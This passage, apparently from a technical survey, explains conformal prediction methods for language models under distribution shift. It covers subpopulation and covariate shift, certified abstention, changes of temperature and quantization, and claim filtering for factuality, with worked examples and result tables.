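The batch of user prompts becomes unnecessary if the developer knows which kinds of query to expect and only their proportions are uncertain. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that user queries are a mixture of kinds that all occur in the calibration set. A classifier estimates the probability λₖ that a new query belongs to kind k. The threshold for that query is the lowest q for which

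Σ λₖ · mₖ(q)/(nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where nₖ is the number of calibration questions of kind k and mₖ(q) is how many of them score at most q. Suppose a threshold of 0.8 covers 96% of exam questions and 66% of practical ones, and a threshold of 0.95 covers 100% and 90%. For a query that is practical with a probability of 80%, the first threshold gives an estimated coverage of 72% and the second gives 92%, so a 90% target requires a threshold higher than 0.8.

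The guarantee holds if the classifier's probabilities are correct for each query, or at least well calibrated within every possible mixture. A second version averages the probabilities over a batch and needs them to be right only on average. A third version doesn't require the developer to label the kinds. For each new query, it keeps only the most similar calibration questions and gives more weight to the closest ones. Wang and colleagues support this version with experiments, not a proof.

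They tested the third version on error detection, working with two of the researchers who had found that thresholds transfer poorly between datasets. The calibration set contained 1,638 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from GSM8K, and the test questions mixed the two in 100 different proportions. On average, both the standard method and the new one caught about the intended share of Llama-3-8B's errors, but the share caught by the standard method varied more across mixtures.

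Trivia and school maths are unusually easy to tell apart, and every test question came from a source in the calibration set. The guarantee also requires that users' practical questions resemble those in the calibration set, and reweighting a benchmark score relies on the same assumption. The method can adapt when the proportions of familiar kinds of query change, but a new kind still needs graded examples.

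### Certified abstention

Software that has to act on one answer could act only when the prediction set contains exactly one, but the coverage guarantee doesn't make this safe. Suppose 90 of 100 sets contain the right answer, and 50 of the 100 have a single member. If all ten failures are among those 50, the software will be wrong 20% of the time it acts.

Certified abstention instead limits the error rate among the answers given. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied it with models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's message. They tried abstention thresholds from strict to lenient on one half of the calibration data and kept the last one that passed before the first failure. A threshold passed if the upper confidence limit on the error rate among answered questions stayed below the target. If calibration and test data are exchangeable,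 the error rate stays within the target with at least 90% probability.

The researchers then tested the rules on nine kinds of shifted data, such as messages to a bank that have 77 possible intents, topics in new proportions and reworded options. They trained each model three times, which made 27 tests per model. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3 with an error target of 10%. The learned risk score combines several signs of uncertainty, including the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones.

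| When the model answers | 0.6B: answered | 0.6B: wrong | 0.6B: tests over 10% | 4B: answered | 4B: wrong | 4B: tests over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction set has one member | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Top probability passes a certified threshold | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned risk score passes a certified threshold | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |

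On the smaller model, the same certification procedure produced three times as many failures with the top probability as with the learned score. A top probability of 60% means something different with four options than with 77, so a single threshold transfers badly between tasks with different numbers of options. A more complex version, which chose among thresholds by each input's distance from the reference data, exceeded the target in 4 and 6 tests, with no clear benefit.

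At a 5% target, that version had no violations with either model, but only because it answered none of the shifted questions with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger. Even when a threshold produces no errors, it takes 45 answered calibration questions to bring the upper limit on its error rate down to 5%, and more if there are any errors.

Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, and some of their tests show that certified rules can fail badly. When they removed the right option from the list, leaving only wrong answers, the full system still answered about 60% of the questions. Detectors that looked for unusual inputs or falling confidence missed almost every change in the proportions of familiar topics, because each message still looked normal. A test that compared the frequencies of the predicted labels caught 95% to 99% of these changes. Density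 ratios could in principle detect them too, since they compare whole collections of prompts.

#### Promising to answer enough

A system can keep its error rate low by answering almost nothing, so a company may also want it to answer a minimum share of queries. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) worked out how much data it takes to certify both an error limit and a minimum share answered under covariate shift. The error limit requires graded benchmark questions, and the share answered requires ungraded user queries. The amounts of both roughly quadruple each time the gap between the promised share and the highest achievable share halves.

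If the developer knows only that the density ratio has some upper limit, in some cases no valid procedure can reliably certify both promises, however much data it has. Certification becomes possible again if the developer divides the queries into groups in advance and the density ratio is constant within each group. In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure certified 583 when it had the true weights and only 8 when it had to estimate them, with no violations in either case. A weighted conformal method without the joint guarantee violated its promises significantly often in 40 settings.

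The researchers also tested a shift from SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles, to NewsQA, which has questions about news stories. The procedure certified no threshold. A later analysis suggested that the model could not achieve the promised share at that error rate, so certifying none was probably correct.

### The same questions with different settings

Coverage can fail even when users ask exactly the questions in the calibration set. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the model's temperature, which controls how strongly probability concentrates on the most likely answers, and its quantization, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Companies change both for reasons unrelated to calibration, such as cost.

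Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 these become about 42%, 32% and 26%, and at 0.5 they become about 66%, 24% and 11%. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but with a threshold of 0.75, the prediction set contains all three answers at the higher temperature and only the first at the lower one.

The audit covered eight small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) in 12 settings, which combined three precisions with four temperatures. The table shows average coverage when the models ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a target of 0.90. The last two columns give the mean and lowest coverage across the 11 other settings used for calibration.

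| Dataset | Calibrated in the same setting | Other settings, mean | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On a fourth dataset, which contains phone commands, the average effects were within a few points of the target. Some models also had higher coverage than intended on DBpedia-14, so a developer can't correct for a change of settings by adding a fixed margin.

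Most of the coverage loss on MMLU-Pro probably comes from temperature. Of the 11 other settings, nine have a different temperature and two differ in precision alone. If those two had kept their coverage at 0.90, the other nine would have averaged 0.58. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either change can do harm by itself, but their averages combine the two changes and so are of little use to a company that only compresses its model.

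Density-ratio weighting can't correct this problem. The prompts are the same in calibration and live use, so the classifier can't tell them apart, the weights all come out near 1, and the threshold stays the same. Pooling calibration data from all 12 settings didn't help much either, with coverage of 0.686 on MMLU-Pro. Calibrating separately in each setting and using the highest threshold restored the target coverage for nearly every model and dataset, but made the sets larger. A developer who knows the live settings can do better by rerunning the calibration questions in those settings. Multiple-choice questions need no new grading, because the answer key still applies.

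### Open-ended answers

These experiments mostly use multiple choice because the list of possible answers is short and complete. A program can score every option, count the options in the prediction set and check whether the correct one is included. A request for an essay or an email has no such list. Pappas and Hassani note that classical conformal methods rely on distances or answer probabilities that require structured outputs.

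One alternative is to build the set from answers the model gives when asked repeatedly. Pappas and Hassani study the trade-off this creates between coverage, the number of attempts and how informative the set is. Sampling also limits coverage. If a model produces the right answer on 10% of tries, 20 tries will include it only 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of the time, so no threshold applied to those 20 answers can reach 90% coverage.

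Another approach keeps a single answer and removes the doubtful parts. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split each answer into claims, score each one for factuality and delete those below a threshold. Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that, with a chosen probability, no false claim remains. If an answer has true claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and a false one with 0.6, the threshold has to be above 0.6, which also removes the true claim with 0.5. Deleting every claim would satisfy the guarantee, so it has to be judged together with how much text remains.

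The researchers warn that the guarantee may be lost if the inputs change drastically, and that factuality for one user or subject can differ from the overall target. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends the guarantee to chosen groups of queries. The extended guarantee also holds under covariate shifts that reweight the queries using functions the developer selected in advance. For example, it holds if the share of medical questions changes, provided the developer included that share in the functions.

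In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine claim filtering with density ratios for queries that keep changing. Their system maintains several estimates of the ratio, each from a different stretch of time, and updates the weights as new prompts arrive, without needing anyone to grade the new answers. They tested it on medical questions, Wikidata questions and WildChat+, a new dataset that adds model answers and factuality labels to real prompts from WildChat. The system stayed closer to the target than methods that assume exchangeability.

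CoFact is therefore one of the few conformal methods with evidence from real user prompts. It assumes that there is no concept shift and that the density ratio has an upper limit, which means every kind of query must have some chance of appearing in the calibration set. Its guarantee applies to the average rate of answers with false claims over the whole period, and that rate approaches the target only as queries and calibration examples accumulate. A week with too many false claims could be offset by a later week in which the system deleted more claims than it needed to.
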